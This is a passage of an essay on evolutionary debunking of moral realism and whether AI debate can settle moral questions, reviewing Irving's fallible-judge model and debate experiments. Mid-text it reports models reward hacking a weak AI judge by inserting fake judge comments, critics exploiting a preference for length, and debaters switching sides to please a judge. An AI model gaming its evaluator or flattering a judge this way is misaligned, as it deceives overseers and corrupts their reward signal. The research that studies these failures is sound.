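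Physics started from evolved perceptions too, so McKay has to explain why his argument doesn't discredit physics. He answers that an ape who misjudged quantities or causes was likely to die sooner, so selection favoured roughly true beliefs about them. Mathematicians and physicists therefore reason from mostly sound starting points, however abstract their conclusions become. Whether mathematical beliefs were useful because they were true is debatable, as Clarke-Doane's doubts about arithmetic showed. But if McKay is right, FitzPatrick's comparison of ethics with mathematics fails because their starting points differ, even if people reason equally well in both.

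A realist could look for moral intuitions that selection did not supply, such as the concern for distant peoples that Shafer-Landau thinks brought no evolutionary advantage. McKay argues that if these intuitions arose by chance, there is no reason to expect them to be accurate. If they came from culture, they were subject to other pressures, since beliefs spread when they encourage large families, conquest or trade, none of which depends on moral truth. McKay adds that selection also weeds out inaccurate faculties, so we have less reason to trust an intuition that it did not influence.

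Cuneo and Shafer-Landau propose that some moral claims, such as that cruelty is wrong, are conceptual truths, and these could be another source of inputs. McKay replies that anyone who understands the word "mermaid" knows that mermaids have tails, but this doesn't show that mermaids exist. Likewise, if "cruelty" already implies wrongness, understanding the word cannot show that any act is really cruel.

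So the realist has to identify an input to the judge's reasoning that responds to moral truth and explain how it does, while the debunker has to show that none of the inputs does. In the debate about distance, the most important input was the judge's intuition that a few extra metres are no excuse for letting the child drown. Alice reasoned well from that intuition. But if the walker's duty had seemed to the judge slightly weaker at twenty metres than at two, equally good reasoning would have supported Bob.

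### Debunking only one side

Alice could concede that evolution discredits some moral intuitions but argue that the discredited ones are Bob's. This is selective debunking, which aims to discredit some moral beliefs but not others. According to the lecture slides *Debunking Arguments*, Peter Singer proposed in 2005 to separate moral judgements that come from people's evolutionary and cultural history from those with a rational basis.

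Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later applied the idea to a problem raised by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick thought that reason requires people to promote everyone's good impartially and also to promote their own, and he could not say which they should do when the two conflict. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that the conflict can be resolved in favour of impartiality.

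De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument depends on partiality and impartial benevolence having different origins. Selection would favour creatures that put themselves and their relatives first, so it can explain why partiality seems right to people whether or not it is. It would not favour creatures that thought everyone's good equally important. The two philosophers conclude that belief in impartial benevolence must have another source, and they suggest reason. The ability to reason helped our ancestors survive, and people could later use it to grasp a principle that did not help them survive.

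In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article named after de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, Crisp (2025) explains their further claim that rational beings should tend to converge on the principle if it is a truth that people can know by reason alone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer find signs of this convergence in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism.

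Suppose Bob takes the more careful position that the duty to help starts to weaken somewhere beyond the pond, and the judge is wavering. Alice could then use de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument in three steps.

1. The judge feels that the child on the other continent has a weaker claim. Selection would have given her this feeling whether or not it was correct, so she should set it aside.
2. She also thinks that one child's good matters as much as another's. Selection would not have favoured this thought, so it probably comes from reason and she should keep it.
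3. Once she sets the feeling aside, nothing is left to support Bob's claim that distance weakens the duty, and the equal importance of the two children supports C.

Bob could accept the first two steps and reject the third. He might say that the two children's lives are equally important but that what the woman owes each child also depends on her relationship to them. A teacher can believe that every pupil in the country matters equally and still have a duty to mark only her own pupils' work. Alice would need a stronger principle about what people must do, such as Sidgwick's maxim that each person is morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as her own. Bob has no reason to accept that principle, and it is less obvious that reason alone supports it.

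Crisp also doubts that evolution explains egoism much better than impartial benevolence. Social life would favour people who cared for their relatives and gave some extra weight to themselves. It would not favour pure egoism, the view that a person has reason to promote only her own good. An egoist can therefore say that her principle is just as hard to explain by selection as impartial benevolence. Crisp adds that most of the traditions de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite base duties on roles or on returning favours, which is very different from impersonal concern for everyone.

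Kahane has similar doubts about the evolutionary claims. He notes that philosophers' opinions about which moral beliefs evolution can explain tend to fit the moral views they already hold. But in his main objection, he grants de Lazari-Radek and Singer's claims about where the beliefs came from.

### Kahane's dilemma

The principle of impartial benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To apply it to the drowning child, Alice has to assume that suffering and dying are bad for the child. Kahane points out that evolution explains the belief that pain is bad more easily than almost any other evaluative belief. He cites Street's suggestion that a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants.

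So if Alice can dismiss Bob's intuition because selection would have produced it anyway, Bob can dismiss her belief that drowning is bad for the child for the same reason. C would then give the woman at the screen no reason to press the button. C would still imply that she owes the distant child as much as she would owe a nearby one, but she would no longer have a reason to think she owes either child anything.

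De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if evolution can explain every theory of what is good for people, this gives no reason to prefer one theory to another. Kahane compares this situation to cult members disagreeing about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them, they should stop believing in it, not resume the argument. Evolution also explains some theories more easily than others. Selection probably did not lead anyone to believe that the best life is one of celibate communion with God. If people kept only the beliefs that selection cannot explain, they might keep this one and give up the belief that suffering is bad.

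Alice could answer, as Parfit might, that reason also supports her belief about suffering. But many people say that reflection also supports their belief that they may favour those close to them. She could appeal to a third factor and argue that if pain is bad, selection led people towards the truth. Kahane replies that if she may rely on strong moral convictions in this way, so may Bob. If she gives up realism, the argument from evolution no longer threatens the belief that pain is bad, but both that belief and partiality then escape it.

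One possible difference is that people seem to learn that pain is bad simply by feeling it. But according to Kahane, people can learn through introspection what pain is like without learning that it is bad. He also doubts that it makes sense to perceive the badness directly if badness is independent of people's attitudes.

He concludes that the argument from evolution undermines both partiality and the belief that suffering is bad, or neither. Perhaps reflection does support impartiality better than partiality. But as Kahane says, if Alice can show this by reasoning alone, she doesn't need to mention evolution.

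### How does a debunker know which processes miss the truth?

Regina Rini raises a more general problem for selective debunking. Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, explains it with her example of a cat. To test whether the cat's eyesight can track spiders, someone might see whether it pounces on spiders and ignores balls of dust. But the tester has to know which objects are spiders. Similarly, to show that a psychological process does not track moral truth, a debunker has to make some moral judgements. If these resemble the judgements she wants to discredit, she should check them too, which requires further moral judgements. Rini argues that this can go on indefinitely, so the debunker never reaches her conclusion.

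In an experiment Yeo discusses, Liao and colleagues asked people whether it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. The side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still kill the five if the one person weren't there to stop it. People's answers varied with which other trolley case, if any, they had read first. Liao and colleagues could conclude that these intuitions are unreliable, because the order in which someone reads about an act makes no difference to whether it is permissible. But Rini thinks people know that the order is irrelevant only by generalising from judgements about particular acts.

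Yeo replies that people may simply see it as part of the idea of morality that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. A debunker can also avoid the regress by pointing to mistakes about non-moral facts. Yeo cites Elizabeth O'Neill's argument that sympathy is a poor guide to when others are in pain, since people attribute less pain to outsiders and feel sympathy for robots.

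Distance is harder to dismiss than reading order, because the distance between the woman and the child is part of the case, while the order in which the judge reads two cases is not part of either. If Alice says that the judge's intuition is unreliable because it responds to distance, she assumes that distance doesn't matter, which is what she and Bob disagree about. She could instead say, without assuming C, that selection would have produced the intuition whether or not distance matters. But selection would also have produced the belief that pain is bad whether or not pain is bad, so Alice faces Kahane's dilemma again.

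Alice can still look for factual mistakes. Perhaps the judge cares less about the distant child because she assumes that the machine might fail or that people there are used to losing children. Alice can correct these assumptions without claiming anything about how distance affects duty. If the judge's intuition remains after the correction, Alice needs some other reason to reject it. Demaree-Cotton warns in *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology* that learning that a belief depends on an irrelevant factor tells us very little about the process that produced it.

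### The long trend towards liberal values

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, thinks history contains evidence that people can reason their way past evolved intuitions. He points to the spread of liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals, and opposing unnecessary violence and coercion. He reports that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In 1800, slavery was legal in much of the world and no country was a democracy by modern standards. Slavery is now illegal everywhere, and about half of all countries were democracies when Huemer wrote. He argues that people's values changed along with their practices.

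Natural selection does not explain the spread of liberal values well. If these values had helped people reproduce throughout human history, they should have appeared much earlier, and if they had not helped, selection would not have favoured them. Even if they began to help only recently, they spread too fast for selection to be the cause. Open racism became unacceptable in the United States within a few decades of the 1960s, and there is no sign that this happened because racists had fewer children. Huemer also doubts that cultures changed at random, because attitudes to slavery, torture, war and votes for women all moved in the same direction.

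He thinks people have a limited ability to see moral truths through reason, though emotion and upbringing often get in the way. Few see far beyond their own society. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but would not extend that tolerance to atheists. Reformers tend to be less biased than their opponents and so to argue better, and many of them hold influential positions. They move their society a little closer to the truth, and the next generation can start from there.

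Huemer argues that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, and slavery is unjust, then people were likely to recognize its injustice and abolish it. On one account of explanation, the injustice of slavery helps explain its abolition because it made abolition predictable. Huemer does not claim that the injustice caused anyone to abolish slavery. But a debunker will ask why beliefs about causally inert facts should become more accurate. Huemer answers that people also have reliable ways of forming mathematical beliefs, although mathematical facts are just as inert. McKay would say that mathematicians had better starting points.

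Nathan Cofnas explains the trend differently. In his view, many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest. People also become more liberal as their societies grow more prosperous and better at suppressing violence, because they find it easier to empathise with others. He argues that neither process tracks moral truth, because evolution can explain moral beliefs that come from empathy. These processes might also explain why so many attitudes changed together, since someone who empathises more easily has a reason to oppose slavery, torture and war.

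Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that Cofnas's explanation is incomplete. For instance, if moral truths concern what it is rational for people to agree to for their own benefit, a realist might deny that self-interest is a poor guide to morality. But such truths depend on people's interests and attitudes, so they would not obviously support the realist reading of a verdict. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, denies that realism can account for moral progress.

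The trend is evidence for Huemer's view only to the extent that it is more likely if his view is true than if one of the rival explanations is. He needs some part of the trend that self-interest and empathy do not predict, such as people adopting a liberal view because of an argument when the view was against their interests and they felt little sympathy for those it helped.

Even if Huemer is right, the trend only weakly supports C. He treats the preference for helping the poor of one's own country as a remaining bias, so Alice could predict that it will fade too. But Bob can oppose slavery, torture and conquest as firmly as Alice and still think that the duty to rescue weakens with distance. Huemer's explanation also assumes that the side closer to the truth tends to argue better. Irving and colleagues hope for something similar in AI debate, so anyone who doubts that the truth has this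 advantage will doubt both Huemer's explanation and their hope.

### What an argument can add

Suppose Alice argues validly for a conclusion C from two premises, and the judge gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.8. The probability that both are true is at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, and since C follows from them, its probability must also be at least 0.7. If the judge previously gave C a probability of 0.5 because she had not noticed the connection, she now has to raise it or become less confident in a premise. The argument has improved her reasoning, but all the support it gives C comes from the premises. If an observer thinks the second premise only expresses an evolved feeling and gives it 0.5 instead of 0.8, the argument guarantees C a probability of only 0.4.

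An argument adds support from outside the judge's intuitions when it brings in facts she can check, such as the clinic's records. It can also reveal a conflict between intuitions. If the judge thinks distance alone always weakens a duty, but also thinks the walker's duty is as strong at twenty metres as at two, at least one of those beliefs is wrong. McKay's scientist could similarly learn something from bad data if two of his measurements contradicted each other, but he could not tell from the contradiction alone which one was wrong. If all his instruments were wrong by the same amount, he would find no contradiction. Likewise, a judge who makes her intuitions consistent may keep the errors they share.

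Separate arguments for the same conclusion add more support if their premises have different sources. Suppose the judge begins with a probability of 0.5 for a conclusion C and hears two arguments, each resting on an intuition with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of C. If the intuitions are independent given the truth or falsity of C, the combined ratio is 9 and the probability of C rises to 0.9. If both come from the same sympathy for children in danger, the second adds nothing and the probability rises only to 0.75. Further examples of drowning children from Alice would not raise it any more, because they would draw on the same sympathy.

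Bob may fail to answer Alice even if there is a good objection, because he learned which objections persuade judges. If a true objection goes against the intuitions of every judge he trained with, he has probably learned not to raise it. His failure to answer is therefore weaker evidence for C than it would be if he could be expected to use any good objection he had.

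## Does debate lead a mistaken judge to the truth?

An argument's support for a moral conclusion comes from its premises, and in a debate the judge has to supply many of them, so it matters what happens when she is mistaken. If she errs at random, people can put the same question to her several times, or to several judges, and go by the majority. Asking again does not remove systematic error, because it is in the same direction each time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set this problem aside in their 2018 formal model by assuming that the judge makes no mistakes at the end of a debate.

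Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed measuring the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. On this measure, a design can do badly even if both debaters are excellent. If the answer that most easily persuades the judge is false, better debaters will find that false answer more reliably.

### A judge with errors in unknown places

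In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, who had by then moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, described a model that allows for a fallible judge. The model treats the judge as an oracle, meaning a source that answers whatever question it receives:

H: X → ΔY.

Here X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. The model uses distributions because a person may answer the same question differently on different days. The key assumption is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The model measures this fraction using a distribution μ, which gives the probability of each question coming up.

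Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. The model adds a rule in Bob's favour.

1. Bob picks a set of questions whose answers he may overwrite.
2. The set must be small. A question drawn at random from μ may fall in it with probability at most ε.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a question in the set, Bob's answer replaces the judge's.

If Alice's statement is false and she relies on the judge's mistakes, she loses, because those mistakes cover at most a fraction ε of questions and Bob can overwrite all of them with the right answers. But Bob can also overwrite correct answers. If both debaters have unlimited abilities, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds up no matter which fraction ε of the answers is wrong, so she loses even with a true statement if she has no such argument.

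For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. Alice claims that it snowed in a town last Tuesday, and 150 of the questions each concern a different witness whose report would settle the matter. Bob can discredit 100 witnesses, but Alice calls one of the other 50. If there had been only one witness, Bob would have discredited them, and Alice would have lost even if it had snowed.

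In the debate about C, the claim that distance does not lessen the duty to save a stranger, Alice's argument depended on the judge's intuition that the walker's duty is as strong at twenty metres as at two. The rule lets Bob overwrite that answer. Alice could try other distances or other kinds of rescue, but questions about whether distance alone weakens a duty probably make up far less than 1% of the questions people ask, so Bob can overwrite the answers to all of them. She would do no better arguing against C, because that case relies on the same questions. The protocol would protect the judge from a mistaken intuition about distance by preventing any intuition about distance from deciding the debate.

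Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, made a similar point with computer programs, though he wasn't sure how relevant it was. Suppose the oracle can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Only a tiny fraction of its answers are relevant to any one program, so if Bob can choose his set of answers to overwrite after hearing which program the debate is about, he can include every answer that would help Alice.

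The rule is also hard to put into practice, because no debater could list every question he wants to overwrite. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it arises. Someone would test the copy on questions drawn from μ to check that it doesn't claim too many. But the copy would need to have worked out most of Bob's strategy in advance, and Irving did not claim to have solved this problem.

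### Which questions does the judge get wrong?

A judge who errs on 100 questions out of 10,000 has an error rate of 1%, but all 100 errors may concern contested moral questions. If 200 of the 10,000 questions are contested moral ones, she would get half of them wrong, and if only 100 are, she would get every one wrong. In general, if a judge's overall error rate is ε and some class of questions makes up a share s of the total, her error rate within that class can be as high as ε/s, up to a maximum of 1.

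Irving therefore distinguished the questions people normally face from the questions at which trained debaters end their debates. The two sets can be very different, because debaters who learn by winning will learn where the judge is easy to mislead, and a debater with a false answer has an incentive to steer the debate there. So a low error rate on normal questions doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the questions where debates end.

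Researchers can at least observe the questions that trained debaters lead to. Irving told Dai that he wanted protocols that would flag an answer as uncertain when those questions differed too much from normal ones. Dai worried that people would face kinds of questions they had never considered, and either give confused answers or need a long time for philosophical reflection. Irving accepted that a protocol that keeps flagging such questions will not be much use if they are all that people most want to ask.

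### Can anyone measure the error rate?

The Institute wants assumptions about judges that researchers can verify by experiment. Dai asked how they could verify ε. An experimenter can count a judge's errors only by comparing the judge's answers with the correct ones, and nobody has a record of the correct answers to many of the questions that people would want to settle by debate.

Irving gave two replies. Sometimes people can get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a team of experts with plenty of time. If they also know μ, they can estimate ε by comparing the judge's quick answers with the team's careful ones. Or they can choose an ε that keeps the system useful, by raising it until the system stops making progress on some task and then lowering it slightly. Irving admitted that this second option was not wonderful. It measures how much caution the system can tolerate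 while remaining useful, rather than how often the judge errs.

The comparison with a careful team works only if the team is more likely than the judge to be right, which is a fair assumption about a fault in a computer program. If a team spends a month thinking about the walker and agrees with the judge, that is good evidence that her quick intuition matches what people think after reflection, which is roughly the target that Irving and Askell set for debate. It is weaker evidence that her intuition is true in the realist's sense. If selection or culture gave the team and the judge the same mistaken starting points, their answers will agree and the estimate of ε will be too low.

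A third participant in the discussion thought Dai was conflating questions whose true answers take a lot of computation to find with questions that have no true answer, where people can only weigh their intuitions against each other and decide what they want. This participant put ethics in the second group. People could still waste most of the value of the future by deliberating badly about ethics, but in this participant's view that is not a problem for researchers trying to make debate work.

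If ethics has no true answers, then ε is undefined for moral questions, unless "wrong" just means "not what the judge would think after reflection". Realists hold that there are true answers, but inert moral facts differ from the results of very large computations. Someone who cannot factor a very large number still knows what a computer would have to do to factor it, and can check the result by multiplying. Nobody has described what extra work would reveal an inert moral fact, or how to tell whether it had succeeded. So a realist who wants to use the ε model has to assume that the judge's moral errors are rare without being able to count them.

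Dai and Irving also disagreed about how far people can get with imperfect philosophy. Irving compared philosophy to Newtonian physics, which is false but works over a wide range. Dai replied that it could be disastrous to build an AI system that used Newtonian physics for every question about the physical world. He also thinks people readily accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. He hopes humanity makes progress when left alone, but fears the process is too fragile to withstand much pressure. Irving answered that physicists began to notice the limits of Newton's theory long before they had anything better. Perhaps debaters could likewise show a judge that her theory is unreliable on a particular question, even if they couldn't teach her the correct theory.

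In the debate about distance, Bob could similarly argue that the judge formed her sense of duty in situations where everyone was nearby, so she shouldn't rely on it for a child on another continent. The reasonable outcome might then be no verdict. But physicists found the limits of Newton's theory by making measurements that conflicted with it, and if McKay is right, ethics has no such outside check.

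### Experiments with human judges

Experimenters have mostly tested debate on questions whose answers they already knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier results, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Debate did better when only the debaters could read the text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, language models argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not see, and human judges did better than model judges. The hidden story played much the same role as the hidden picture of a cat or a dog. In later tests where the debaters knew nothing that was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently work better than asking the judge directly.

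Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether debate can correct people who begin with a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then concluded that they were not viable. Someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to prefer the false statement.

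Each participant went through the same steps.

1. She chose between a true and a false general statement about the topic.
2. She chose between the two specific statements and rated her confidence from 0 to 100.
3. She read a debate in which two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two specific statements, with three turns each of at most 100 words.
4. She chose between the specific statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

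The five experiments had 507 participants in total, but the main result comes from the 92 who followed exactly these steps. Another 80 questioned an AI adviser that defended one statement without an opponent.

| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55.3 | 66.2 |
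| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61.2 | 69.6 |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |

The overall gain from debate is statistically significant (p = .028). The percentages imply that 54 of the 92 judges began with the wrong answer and 19 of them switched to the right one, while 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. So debate moved judges towards the truth much more often than away from it, but most who began with the wrong answer kept it.

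The 45 judges with a false general belief come closest to the mistaken judge of debate theory. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong after the debate. With so few people, this gain is not statistically significant on its own. If judges are equally accurate whichever statement is true, the likelihood ratio of a verdict from one of these judges is 0.444/0.556, or about 0.8. Her verdict is therefore slight evidence against the answer she chose. The ratio was 0.25 before the debate, so the debate made her verdict much less misleading. For all 92 judges, the ratio after the debate was about 1.4.

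Participants who consulted the single adviser became no more accurate, but their confidence rose more than that of participants who read a debate. The adviser defended the false statement as often as the true one, and nobody pointed out its mistakes. After a debate, confident judgements were more likely to be right. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judgements after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those in which the judge's confidence was at least 85. When they sorted judges into groups of three and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

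The experiment tested debate under easier conditions than some real uses would. The debaters had to defend the statements the experimenters gave them and didn't know what the judge believed, so they couldn't search for a falsehood she would find especially easy to accept. The experimenters also deliberately chose unfamiliar topics. Someone who has never thought about mirror-image molecules has little reason to resist changing her mind about them, whereas most people have had feelings about strangers and neighbours since childhood. Judges who began with low confidence did gain about four percentage points more than confident ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

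### Experiments with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models, with mixed results. Without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. To create mistaken judges, the researchers told models to hold the false general belief but revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Under these instructions, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. It is hard to know what this shows about belief, since a model that doesn't change its answer may just be following the instruction to play a part.

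Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help a judge more when it gives her information she lacks than when she has to revise a belief she already holds. If so, debate should work better for the clinic's records than for the judge's intuition about distance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate helps a model judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. One model proposed a solution, and a critic (another copy of that model) agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also evaluated solutions that only the proposer had defended.

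The researchers tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. On three of them, the critic improved the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises right and wrong solutions.) On the other two pairings the critic made no difference. Debate helped where two conditions held together:

- The critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was on her own.
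- The judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check, not as testimony to summarise.

When the judge was gpt-oss-20B, neither condition held. Reviewers found that the judge had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16–31% with one. In the successful pairings, the judges kept checking and ended up about as accurate as their critics. Later rebuttals added almost nothing to the critic's opening statement. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and they did not test questions without checkable answers.

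Both conditions are difficult to apply to C. To find out whether an AI critic is better than the judge at telling true moral claims from false ones, researchers would already need to know which claims are true. The judge would also have trouble checking the critic's objections. She can check an objection to a program by running the program on an example, but if Bob objects that duties fade somewhere beyond the pond, she can only look for inconsistencies in what he says and then consult her intuition. A critic with better moral judgement than hers might therefore be unable to convey it to her.

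### What happens when debaters train against a judge?

The debaters in these experiments did not learn from the verdicts. In AI debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it, they would, and so could learn to exploit the judge's errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model learns to produce whatever another model approves of.

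The researchers first trained a model to solve problems alone, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge approved more and more of its solutions, but after a while fewer of them were correct. The model had learned tricks such as adding fake judge comments to its solutions. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them.

They then trained a model to play both the solver and a critic rewarded when the judge rejects the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, but this was only slightly above the 72.6% peak of the solver trained without a critic. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

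So an opponent can protect a weak judge, but only with suitable rules. When critics had no word limit, their criticisms grew longer and they won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge. They also note that a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. One version of the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to find fault with them anyway because it earned no reward for confirming them.

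Kenton and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on the hope that truth is easier to defend. They gave a critic the solutions and rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant attacking a wrong solution or supporting a right one. The critic learned slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying the solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately. The critic could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones, but had trouble convincing the judge. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent.

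They caution that value judgements may behave differently from mathematics. Without an objective answer to rely on, a model judge may find it much harder to distinguish sound reasoning from flattery or merely plausible arguments. The researchers discovered the lone solver's cheating by comparing the curve for the judge's approval with the curve for the number of correct answers. If they trained debaters on moral questions, they would have only the approval curve, so they could not tell whether rising approval meant that the arguments were getting better or that the debaters were getting better at exploiting the judge.

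### Debates about moral questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on moral questions, so they could not measure accuracy. They collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas and some matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four language models for their views and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers when the wording changed. The four models then debated each other, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. The researchers measured each debater's persuasiveness by how often it won.

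The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever defended it. In debates where both sides spoke at once, it gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters and orders of presentation, and about 85% of them favoured the same stance. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. Another possible explanation is that the stance that won most often was usually true and the judge recognised it. The win rates fit both explanations, and the researchers could not decide between them without knowing the true answers.

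When the debaters took turns, the judge also picked the second speaker too often in nearly every pairing. Speaking order has nothing to do with which side of a moral dilemma is right, so we can tell, without knowing any of the right answers, that at least some of these verdicts were unreliable.

Each model won more often when it defended the view it had expressed before the debates. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, if lying means saying what one doesn't believe. But a debater can sincerely defend a false view, and if all the debaters had picked up the same moral error from their training, the one defending that error would have the advantage. The judge, also a language model, may have shared the debaters' beliefs, in which case a debater that argued for its own view was often arguing for what the judge already believed.

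Debaters may also fail to challenge a mistaken judge. Before some debates, the researchers described to the model a judge whose character conflicted with the model's own view, then let the model choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour. Debaters also choose their own answers in the original proposal, so if both decide to please the judge, she will never hear the argument against the answer she favours.

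### Are AI systems too persuasive to judge?

The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments read a few hundred words from each side. A longer exchange with a stronger system might influence people more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by a team that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, presents four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed against ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters to change people's minds. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

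The advantage seems to come from how much information the systems can produce and how quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. This fits what Kenton and colleagues saw when their critics had no word limit.

These were contests in persuasion, with no opponent to correct what the AI system said. In a debate both sides have the same power to persuade, so that power need not favour the false side. But a judge facing two such systems must decide between two large bodies of information, most of which she doesn't have time to check. In a moral debate she may also mistake the quantity of facts for support on the moral question. Bob could describe a hundred true and well-documented cases of people who felt less responsible for distant strangers. The judge might then be more inclined to think that people are right to feel this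 way, though the cases are only evidence that they often do.

### What carries over to ethics

Many moral questions depend partly on ordinary facts, and there the experiments with known answers are relevant. Suppose a donor can support one of two clinics. One saves more lives, and the other treats patients who are worse off. The judge has to find out which clinic is which, and then decide which consideration matters more. Let f be the probability that she gets the facts right and q the probability that her moral principle is the true one. If the two are independent, the probability that she picks the right clinic is

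fq + (1 − f)(1 − q),

because she also picks the right clinic if she gets both wrong.

Suppose debate improves her grasp of the facts as much as it improved the judges' accuracy in Carro and colleagues' main experiment, so that f rises from 0.413 to 0.576. If q is 0.9, the probability that she picks the right clinic rises from 0.43 to 0.56. If q is 0.5, it stays at 0.5. If q is 0.2, it falls from 0.55 to 0.45, because a judge with the wrong principle is more likely to pick the wrong clinic when she knows which clinic is which. So even when debate corrects factual mistakes, its effect on the moral verdict depends on how good the judge's moral principles are.

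In the experiments, a single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate, so letting one system argue a moral question unopposed is risky. The second speaker also had an advantage, and judges preferred long criticisms. Neither effect has an obvious connection with whether the question is moral or factual, so it would be sensible to vary the speaking order and limit length in both kinds of debate.

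C does not depend on any fact that Alice and Bob still dispute. Researchers could nonetheless repeat Carro and colleagues' experiment with C, asking people for their view before and after a debate. Suppose the result matched the one for scientific topics, with 19 of 54 opponents of C coming to accept it and only 4 of 38 supporters giving it up. Carro and colleagues could call that pattern a move towards the truth because they knew which statements were true. With C, the same numbers would show only that Alice's case persuades more people than Bob's. Whether someone thought the 19 had been corrected or misled would depend on whether that person believed C.

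## Do AI judges or larger panels add independent evidence?

A realist who distrusts the human judge could replace her with an AI system or a panel of many judges. But an AI system's moral judgements have a history that begins with human judgements, so they are not free of the debunkers' story just because the system had no ancestors who needed to feed their children or repay favours.

### How AI systems can inherit moral errors

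A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models therefore tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training text. If most writers treat distant strangers as less important, a model learns to write the same way, whether or not distance lessens a duty.

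Developers then usually train the model on human ratings. People compare its answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers like those. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that the ethics of current AI systems ultimately reflects their makers' moral principles. An error that writers and raters share can survive both stages of training. If a debunker can explain the writers' belief without mentioning moral facts, she can explain the model's answer by adding that it learned from the writers.

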